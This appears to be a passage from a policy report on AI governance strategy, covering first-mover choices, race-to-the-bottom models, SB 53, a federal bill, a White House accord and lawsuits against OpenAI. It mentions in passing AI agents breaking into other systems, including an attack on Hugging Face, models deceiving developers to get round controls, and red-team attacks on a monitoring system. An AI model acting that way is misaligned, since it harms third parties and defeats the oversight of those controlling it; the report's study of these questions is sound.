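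A pilot who doesn't report a mistake therefore gives up some protection. In the earlier calculation, protection that reduced the harm of disclosing from 10 to 4 would make silence the worse choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 16%, rather than 40%.

The FAA's separate arrangement for airlines is closer to what AI developers would need. The agency can forgo a civil penalty if an airline promptly reports an unintentional violation, stops it and agrees to a lasting fix. The airline must normally report the violation before the agency learns of it some other way. A similar rule for AI would have favoured Anthropic's approach in July over waiting until a newspaper asked. It might also have suited Google, which did inform the federal authorities, because a confidential report would count as long as someone passed the lesson on to other developers.

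Such a scheme would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed another company. It would better suit what OpenAI's staff saw in late May, when agents were reaching the internet but nobody yet knew of a victim. Companies have the least reason to publicise near misses like this, even though early warning of them would help competitors most.

AI has no equivalent of the FAA, and a federal promise of leniency would not necessarily stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Protecting reports could also harm the public, since a company could use the protection to keep embarrassing facts out of court. Removing names works in aviation because there are thousands of pilots, but AI has only a handful of leading developers, several of which share a tester, so most people in the field could guess whose model a report described.

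## Should a company that moves first take an aggressive or a conservative position?

A company that adopts a governance practice before its rivals has to decide how demanding to make it. It could publish a short statement of principles that any rival can match in a week, or it could let outsiders examine its internal records and publish what they find. A modest first version could keep the whole industry's practice modest for years, because rivals, legislators and customers tend to start from whatever version they see first. The modest option may nonetheless look wiser after 2026, when OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' break-ins and California then cited the company's own publications in a lawsuit.

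The best choice for the company may not be the best one for the public, because a company bears the full burden of its own strict practices while much of the benefit goes to people outside it.

### What a first mover gains

Research on first movers mostly concerns companies that launch a new kind of product. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three main advantages. A pioneer can stay ahead technically because it has more experience or wins the race for patents. It can secure scarce resources before anyone else. Its customers may find it difficult or expensive to switch to a later brand.

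The advantages a first mover gains from experience, scarce resources and switching costs all have rough counterparts in governance. A developer that has hosted outside evaluators for a year knows what access they need and which disputes about confidentiality will come up. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and the six METR researchers who work inside Anthropic have less time for other developers. Once customers have built their purchasing questionnaires around one company's safety report, they find a report organised differently harder to use.

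Lieberman and Montgomery's later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, objects to popular writing that treats first-mover advantages as almost automatic. UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip on entrepreneurs* notes that they had already warned of disadvantages in 1988. Pioneers can have far higher start-up costs than followers, and newer technology can make their work obsolete. A strict set of AI tests, for example, could become obsolete in about a year.

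Setting a governance standard also differs from launching an ordinary product because the company wants rivals to copy its work rather than trying to stop them. It wants this even though they will benefit from the work without paying for it.

### The case for an aggressive position

An aggressive position gives outsiders something to compare other companies with. Before September 2026, nobody could criticize OpenAI for denying evaluators employee-like access, because no developer offered it. By November, critics were calling OpenAI's four pilots narrow compared with Anthropic's arrangement with METR. OpenAI would have looked more generous if Anthropic had offered METR only a few weeks of testing.

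The first version can also influence legislation while legislators are still deciding what to require. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that three days after Amodei published his pledge, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also helped set the agenda by proposing an industry standards body in July, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing.

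A demanding commitment may attract staff and customers who care about safety, but the evidence is thin. People may join Anthropic for the pay or the research, and companies may buy its models because they work well. The US Department of Defense gave xAI a large contract days after xAI released a model with no model card.

Learning early is a more certain benefit, because the company gets it even if no rival follows. When a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, Anthropic learned of several vulnerabilities that it could then fix.

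### What an aggressive position costs

Strict practices take time, and a company may worry that any delay will let its rivals get ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to estimate how much a delay lowers a company's chance of winning. Gan models three AI companies competing for a commercial prize, and each month of head start raises a company's odds against a rival by about 8%. By that formula, a company one month behind two level rivals has a 32% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If it falls a year behind, its chance drops to 17%. A careful outside evaluation takes roughly a month, so by this estimate it would barely lower a company's chance, while a year's pause would roughly halve it. But Gan chose the 8% figure to make the companies in the model race at an assumed speed, rather than measuring it.

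A company also becomes accountable for what it writes. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Outsiders can easily show that a company broke a promise to run a named test every three months, but they would struggle to do so if it had only promised to test "as appropriate".

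Rivals may not copy a strict commitment. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, committed to annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework, and Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of the twelve companies on that criterion. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. The leaders could have copied these examples but mostly have not. Rivals are probably more likely to copy a strict commitment if it comes from a company they regard as a serious competitor. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

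Finally, a company that later goes back on a commitment may end up worse off than if it had promised less, as Anthropic found when it dropped its pledge to pause. Such a reversal can hurt customers as well as supporters. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* points out that many businesses count a supplier's safety policy among their own protections. If the supplier weakens its policy, their risk changes whether they notice or not.

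### The case for a conservative position, and its main danger

More companies can adopt a modest practice than an aggressive one, and they can do it sooner. A small developer that can't spare staff to support resident evaluators can still publish a system card or commission a short test. Wide adoption is especially valuable when the danger comes from the least careful company, as when criminals can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

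A conservative position also leaves room to correct mistakes. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework originally defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. The next version refers only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. The vaguer wording may be wiser if nobody can measure a doubling reliably, but it also makes it harder to establish that a model has crossed the threshold.

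Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has revised a policy because it learned something or because it wanted fewer obligations. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. xAI drew much less criticism for them than Anthropic did for version 3.0 of its policy, although Anthropic explained its reasons at length. So a company that promises little can later weaken its policy without drawing much criticism.

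The main danger of a low standard is that companies stop trying to exceed it. Once every company meets it, none can easily be accused of falling behind, and each has less reason to do more. Auditors write checklists to match, and customers stop asking questions. The American chemical industry accepted self-assessment as sufficient for about 16 years. Something similar may be happening with AI frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment in any of the twelve frameworks to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so no company looked worse than its rivals for leaving it out.

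### Racing to the bottom

A company considering a strict position must consider whether its rivals will match that position or overtake the company. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pessimistic case. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its chance of avoiding disaster equals the safety level it chose.

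Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead in skill and everyone knows it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. Whether it does so depends on its enmity, the model's term for how much it would mind losing. A runner-up that sees no value in a rival's success will prefer its own 30% chance of succeeding safely. But if it values a rival's safe success at 80% of its own, it will let the leader win, because a 50% chance of 0.8 is worth more than a 30% chance of 1.

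The leader chooses its safety level with this in mind. With full enmity, it can go no higher than 0.2, because the runner-up could beat anything higher by cutting its own safety. With the milder enmity, it can be completely safe. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can make disaster more likely. Better information about one another's capabilities can do the same, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to cut corners. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that a firm that cuts safety to improve its chances encourages its competitors to do the same.

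The model assumes a race with a finish line and one winner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) questions whether AI development must be like this. Companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and those that come later can benefit from the leader's research and from clearer regulation. If being first matters less, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

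They ask what would make companies cooperate on safety. In an invented example that illustrates their reasoning, two companies each decide whether to invest in a safeguard. Each gets 3 if both invest and 1 if neither does. If only one invests, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company therefore does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does.

Suppose customers or regulators penalise a company that skips the investment while its rival invests, reducing its payoff from 4 to 2. Investing then becomes the better choice for a company that is more than 50% confident that its rival will invest too. If the payoff for investing alone also rises from 0 to 0.5, the company needs to be only about 33% confident. Companies can therefore make cooperation more likely by building trust and by limiting what a company loses if its trust is misplaced.

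Askell and colleagues also explain why drug companies don't abandon safety to get ahead of competitors, even though they gain from reaching the market early. Law, liability and customers have raised the minimum level of safety that a company must meet. These pressures are weaker for AI companies, so a strict company has less protection against a careless rival.

### Racing to the top

In Amodei's "race to the top", competition pushes companies toward responsible practices instead of away from them, because rivals copy these practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave interpretability research as an example. Anthropic invested early in studying what happens inside its models, and other companies later did more of this work. He accepted that Anthropic loses some of its advantage when rivals catch up, but he thought the result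 was better for everyone.

Interpretability is a favourable example for Amodei's "race to the top" argument. A company can hire a research team without delaying any product, and what it learns may improve its models. Google's researchers had also studied the inside of neural networks before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic was not the only possible influence. The argument would be more convincing if Amodei could point to a practice that rivals adopted even though it cost them money or slowed them down.

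His argument also requires Anthropic to stay among the leaders, since rivals are unlikely to imitate a company that has fallen behind. That gives Anthropic a safety reason to build more powerful models as quickly as its competitors, which is also what its investors want. Critics who think the race itself is the main danger see this as a serious flaw in the argument. Supporters reply, as Anthropic did when it gave up its pledge to pause, that other companies would keep racing whatever Anthropic did.

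The AI Monitor takes version 3.0 as evidence that even a company known for its concern about safety could not keep a strict promise under competition. It still sees value in voluntary commitments. For example, they give employees words to use when managers drift from what the company promised, and they can later become contract terms.

Both races can happen at once, upwards on practices that hardly slow development and downwards on anything that would delay a major model.

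Gan's results suggest that one company can achieve little by slowing down alone. In the main scenario, three companies each spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one company cuts that share to almost nothing, its rivals slow only slightly and the chance falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares to 10%, it falls to 52%. A moderate limit on everyone reduces the risk more than extreme restraint by one company. However, each company would gain by breaking such a limit, so Gan expects a voluntary one to fail. The scenario's numbers come largely from one group's judgments about a hypothetical future, and the model covers the speed of development, not the strictness of audits or disclosures.

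### A worked example

In this invented example, a leading company chooses how strict to make a new practice, on a scale from 0 to 10. The strictest versions that its five rivals will accept are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. A rival that finds the practice too strict does nothing. Total strictness is the leader's choice multiplied by the number of companies that adopt it, including the leader.

| Strictness the leader chooses | Companies that adopt it | Total strictness |
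|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 |

If each company's strictness reduces harm by the same amount, the leader should choose a strictness of 7 rather than the highest possible, because at 9 it loses too many followers. If harm depends on the least strict company, the leader should choose 2, because any higher choice leaves at least one rival doing nothing.

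The leader can't observe these limits, and a rival has reason to understate its own. Suppose the rival expected to accept 7 will accept only 6. Choosing 7 then gives a total of 14, while choosing 4 gives 20. By choosing 7 over 4, the leader risks losing 6 units to gain 1. A company that is unsure how its rivals will respond therefore has good reason to aim a little lower.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that rivals adopt all of the practice or none of it. If each rival instead copies as much as it is willing to, the total is still 12 when the leader chooses 2, but it rises to 32 when the leader chooses 7 and 36 when it chooses 9. The leader then loses nothing by being strict, apart from its own costs. OpenAI did something like this partial copying in November, when it adopted part of what Anthropic had offered evaluators. But a rival that copies only part of a practice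 may use the same name for a much weaker version.

A company that moves first has to consider whether its practice still works when a rival adopts only part of it. Some do, since an evaluator with limited access can still find some problems, and a short incident report can still warn other developers. But if companies audit themselves against different parts of a common standard, they lose most of the benefit of sharing one.

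### Tiers

A leader can try to get both wide adoption and high strictness by offering two tiers. Suppose the leader in the example offers tiers of 7 and 2. The leader and the two strictest rivals adopt the upper tier, and the other three companies adopt the lower one. The total is 27, which is higher than any single tier achieved.

The lower tier could make it easy for strict rivals to do less. If both settle for 2, the total falls to 17, which is worse than the 21 from offering only 7. If only one settles, the total is 22, slightly better than the single standard. If both rivals make the same choice, tiers give a higher expected total when the chance that they stay strict is above 40%.

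A leader can make settling for a lower tier less attractive by giving each tier its own name and insisting that companies say which one they have adopted. Anthropic has not done this for its three levels of evaluator access. The label "embedded evaluator" would be more informative if it applied only to people with a defined minimum of access and a right to publish.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

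A company that fears being the only one to make a commitment can make it conditional on what other companies do. The matching clauses already in AI frameworks let a company weaken its commitments to match its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

A condition can also lead a company to do more. A company could promise to adopt a costly practice once two named rivals agree to do the same. It would risk nothing, because the practice would start only if the others joined. In the worked example, the rivals that accept 7 and 9 might take up such a promise, while the one that accepts only 2 would ignore it. But every company can wait for another to go first. OpenAI made an unusually bold promise of this general kind in 2018, as Askell and colleagues recall. It said that if a safety-conscious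 project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The promise applies only if OpenAI considers the competitor safety-conscious, and companies rarely describe one another that way.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had done on the previous turn, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A conditional promise may therefore be least reliable when a company is falling behind, which is also when it has most reason to see a rival's behaviour as careless. Companies face lawyers, boards and public scrutiny that people playing a game don't, so they may be less influenced by falling behind.

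Conditional commitments need someone other than the company to decide whether the condition has been met. An evaluator that works with several developers could confirm that a rival had dropped a safeguard before anyone else relaxed theirs. Leading companies could also get some of this information by testing one another's models, as Elon Musk suggested in September. Without a neutral check, one misunderstanding could lead one company after another to relax its safeguards. Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness in such arrangements for this reason.

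### Strict process, open thresholds

A company can be strict about how it makes decisions and flexible about the technical limits it uses. For example, it could promise that outsiders will review every major model before release and that its board will see their report, without setting the test score at which it must stop.

Stelling and colleagues' results support this division. AI companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but suitable ways to measure AI risk may not exist yet. A company that commits to a detailed measurement today may have to abandon it next year, whereas its reasons for having an independent risk officer are unlikely to change.

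A company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants companies to be required to fix the problems testers find, with clear rules about who is responsible. A strict process should therefore include at least one consequence, such as delaying a release until a named executive has answered the evaluators in writing. This commitment is much weaker than a promise to pause, but a company could keep it even when its rivals are close.

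### Pilots with an end date

A pilot limits how much a company can lose. If evaluators leak secrets or waste staff time, the company can change the terms at the end of the pilot without breaking a promise. In the two-company example, a pilot is one way to reduce the loss from investing alone, which lowers the confidence a company needs before it will go first. Askell and colleagues favour this gradual approach to openness, arguing that if companies open up in stages, each has less to gain by cheating at any one stage and more reason to expect the others to continue.

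Pilots also allow a company to take credit for a practice it never fully adopts. It can run one small trial after another, or let a trial end without announcing that it won't be replaced. METR's early access to new models seems to have lapsed in this way after 2023. A company that means to continue can publish the date of its decision and the basis for it. OpenAI and Transluce have partly done this by planning a second assessment for early 2027.

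### Auditing

For auditing, the evidence favours a fairly conservative position. AI auditors don't yet have agreed criteria, so a company that commits to its own detailed standard may find that nobody else uses it. An audit is also more useful if several companies undergo the same one. A sensible first step would be for an auditor with no other significant business with the company to check each year whether it ran the tests and reviews promised in its framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for roughly annual outside reviews limited to procedural compliance, and G42 has made a similar promise.

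A check like this would probably not make models much safer by itself, judging by the certification of chemical companies. In Gan's model, if audits made safety research more productive, companies would feel able to race faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. The argument for starting small is that it gives auditors a common base to build on. That is a good argument only if the first standard has a date for revision, which the White House accord lacks.

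### Evaluation

The evidence favours a more aggressive position on outside evaluation, particularly on evaluators' access and right to publish. Evaluators have found real faults when developers gave them internal access, and a developer benefits from knowing about these faults whether or not rivals follow. If Gan's formula is anywhere near right, a month's delay is a small loss by comparison. Rivals can also copy part of a generous arrangement, so the leader faces a less stark choice between strictness and wide adoption than in the first version of the worked example.

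Other companies may adopt weaker terms than a strict first mover, as OpenAI did in its narrower pilots, but some of the stricter terms have spread. A first mover can reasonably use pilots to settle practical details such as office access and the length of a visit. It should be firmer about what evaluators may publish, because it will be most tempted to change that term after a bad report.

### Failure disclosure

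The public would benefit most from an aggressive position on disclosure, but the company that takes it may well lose. A company's report on its failures can help other developers find theirs, as OpenAI's helped Anthropic, even if none of them publishes one. If the worked example's scale measured openness about failures, one company at 9 would be valuable even if all its rivals stayed at 0.

A company still has reasons to be careful about what it discloses. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous, so a detailed report on how quickly a company's research is speeding up could do harm as well as good. Gan finds that fuller openness would have the opposite effect, because if all the companies published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But Gan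 accepts that real companies publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who would read the results. Reports on failures and broken safeguards reveal less commercially valuable information and help other developers see what to check.

Disclosure also brought lawsuits and hostile headlines in 2026, while Google's long silence did it little harm. Given that, a profit-seeking company with a good lawyer would probably choose a conservative position, and its rivals would have no reason to object. A company that wants to go further could commit in advance to a deadline for telling victims and other developers, and allow itself longer to publish a full account. It would then be making the promise before its lawyers and press office had a particular failure to play down.

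## What changes when laws and courts take up a voluntary practice?

An AI company can drop a voluntary practice by editing its website, but once a legislature has made the practice compulsory, or a court treats it as part of reasonable care, dropping it can bring a fine or a lawsuit. A government can also persuade several companies to make the same public promise, which creates no new legal duty but gives reporters a date on which to ask whether the companies have kept it.

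### California's Senate Bill 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It made frameworks compulsory because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

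The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models have the heaviest duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| Practice | What leading developers already did | What SB 53 requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published one and changed it when they chose | Publish one, comply with it, review it yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
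| System card | Usually published one, sometimes weeks late | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results by the time of release |
| Outside evaluation | Invited some testers on their own terms | Describe their approach to it and report how far outsiders were involved |
| Incident reports | Published some, at a time of their choosing | Report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
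| Models used inside the company | Seldom reported on them separately | Send the state summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Staff who raise concerns | Followed their own policies | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation |

The biggest change is that developers now have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks. A developer that broke its framework in 2024 risked embarrassment, whereas the state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group.

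The deadline for system cards might not have applied to Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose card came late, because the law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, and Google had called that release experimental. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Whether it counts as one would now depend on how much computing power went into training it.

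California asked for much less on outside evaluation. A developer has to describe its approach to using third parties, but it does not have to use any. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Legislators thus wrote into law the practice that most leading companies had already adopted, but did not require outside evaluation, which few had adopted.

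The rule on incidents is new but narrow. A "critical safety incident" has to involve death, injury or a realised catastrophe, apart from one category for models that deceive their developers. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Google's three intrusions, which the company says its model broke off, almost certainly fell outside the rule.

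Reports under SB 53 are also confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary. The law would therefore not have ended Google's seven weeks of public silence. The summary could warn other developers without naming anyone, as NASA's reporting scheme does for pilots, but unlike that scheme, SB 53 does not protect companies from penalties in return for reporting.

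### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's model but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside review by adding an annual independent audit.

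The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category fits the events of 2026 much better than anything in SB 53.

The code also asks developers to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which resembles the promise in Anthropic's original framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code may not stop a company that has loosened its framework.

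Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the underlying duties in the AI Act still apply to both companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern those who audit or certify AI. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. The original version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would give developers a strong incentive to get certified. It would also make the certifier's quality very important, because an injured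 person could lose a case because of the certificate.

### The federal bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that reused much of California's law, including the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophe. It also had the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A practice that one company had announced on its website had become a template for a proposed national law in under three years.

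The draft went well beyond California on audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether the developers were following their own frameworks. Auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

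Obernolte introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set different duties for developers of different sizes. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

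The hardest dispute is over state regulation. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models. A federal law of that kind sets maximum as well as minimum requirements, so a state that wanted stricter rules after an accident would have to wait for Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also extend incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

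Keith (2026) notes in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats won control of the House in November and that Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee that holds the bill. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The White House accord

The companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 accepted four layers of control, which the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside "auditor or evaluator" will independently assess the same thing. An independent board committee will receive the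 reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with either a thorough yearly audit by a critical nonprofit or a short review by a consulting firm it already employs.

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on one (CNA, 2026). By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place to stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls. The wording is weaker for the board committees, which the companies "will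 aim" to convene by the same date.

These deadlines are easier for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already worked with outside evaluators. A company starting from nothing had four weeks over Christmas to choose an auditor, agree on access and sign a contract, which favours auditors who are available and undemanding.

The government cannot fine a company for missing these dates, but a company that falsely claimed to have met them could break other laws. SB 53, for example, forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company copied the four layers into the framework it publishes in California, it would have to comply with them there.

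### What courts make of custom

Courts can also give a voluntary practice legal force without new legislation. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at what others in the trade do. A company that skipped a precaution its competitors all took will have trouble defending itself. Following common practice is evidence in a company's favour, but it does not settle the case.

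The best-known ruling on this point concerned two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The owner could argue that most tug companies did not supply radios, and the appeals court accepted that only one line routinely did.

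The court found the owner liable anyway in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required. Radios were cheap and reliable, and a captain without one could not receive storm warnings.

The ruling gives the first company to adopt a precaution some influence over rivals that refuse to. The one line that supplied radios helped show that doing so was practical. Similarly, a plaintiff could point to METR's researchers at Anthropic as evidence that a developer can let outsiders examine its internal systems and stay in business. A rival that had not allowed this might then have to explain why, even if most of the industry had not allowed it either.

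In a later case, from 1947, Hand wrote that a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an outside test costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point. The test prevents $10 million in losses on average, so a developer that skipped it would be careless under this formula, whether or not its rivals ran it.

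Nobody can yet estimate the probability for a frontier model with any confidence. A plaintiff must also have suffered harm and must show that the missing precaution would have prevented it. A judge may therefore still fall back on industry custom, as American courts traditionally have in medical cases. If the industry's customary precautions are modest, careless developers would benefit.

### When a promise becomes a legal claim

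Online privacy offers a precedent for holding companies to promises that no law required. Early websites published privacy policies by choice. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities, a popular host of personal web pages, of misleading users about what it did with their information. The commission relied on its general power to act against deceptive business practices. In 2003 California passed a law requiring commercial websites that collected personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. SB 53 imposes much the same requirement for safety frameworks.

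California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges deception under the state's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and adds a claim under its public nuisance law. Both laws are much older than frontier AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies and pressing on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

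The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI promised. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing exposed a large number of people to harm, and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. A developer that disclosed nothing about its test environments could avoid a claim that it had misled people about them, but that would not be a defence to a nuisance claim.

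The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the roughly 80 incidents that OpenAI reported counted as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

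OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the attack it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on either claim. The outcome could show whether a general statement such as "we test in secure environments" is specific enough to be misleading. A ruling for OpenAI on that point would make vague assurances legally safer for every developer.

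Other plaintiffs are testing similar arguments. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman includes counts of negligence and strict liability as well as deception, PPC Land reports. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of ignoring experts' warnings while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Four days before California sued, a group of campaign organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under that law have to show that they lost money or property.

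Lawsuits can also reveal information that voluntary reporting does not. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and the Los Angeles Times reports that detailed questions remained unanswered. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to hand over documents.

### Why specific promises become riskier

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less in it. Suppose a developer has eight models and promises to run a particular test on each every three months. It has 32 deadlines a year, and if it misses one in 20, it will average between one and two violations a year. A competitor that promises to test its models "periodically" may test them less often without committing a violation.

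Anthropic's early shortfalls show how easily a careful company could be fined under SB 53. The company admitted four, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Had the law applied at the time, the four could in theory have led to fines of up to $4 million. The law scales fines to the severity of the violation, so the penalty for a three-day delay would presumably be small. But its good-faith exception covers only a company's statements about risk and compliance, not an honest failure to follow its framework. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it against making specific promises and against candidly disclosing when it breaks them.

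In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic could then make ambitious commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy without clearly exposing itself to fines. This may not work, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits that definition.

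Version 3.0 of the policy, which had weaker commitments, followed two months later. One would expect this if legal risk were discouraging firm promises, but the reasons Anthropic gave for the change would have applied even without any law.

An early dispute about compliance also centred on unclear wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Its defence would have been weaker if the framework had been clearer.

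Other companies, including xAI and OpenAI, had started to loosen their frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53. They may have seen regulation coming, but competition alone could explain the changes. So far the frameworks are only suggestive evidence that the law has made companies' promises vaguer.

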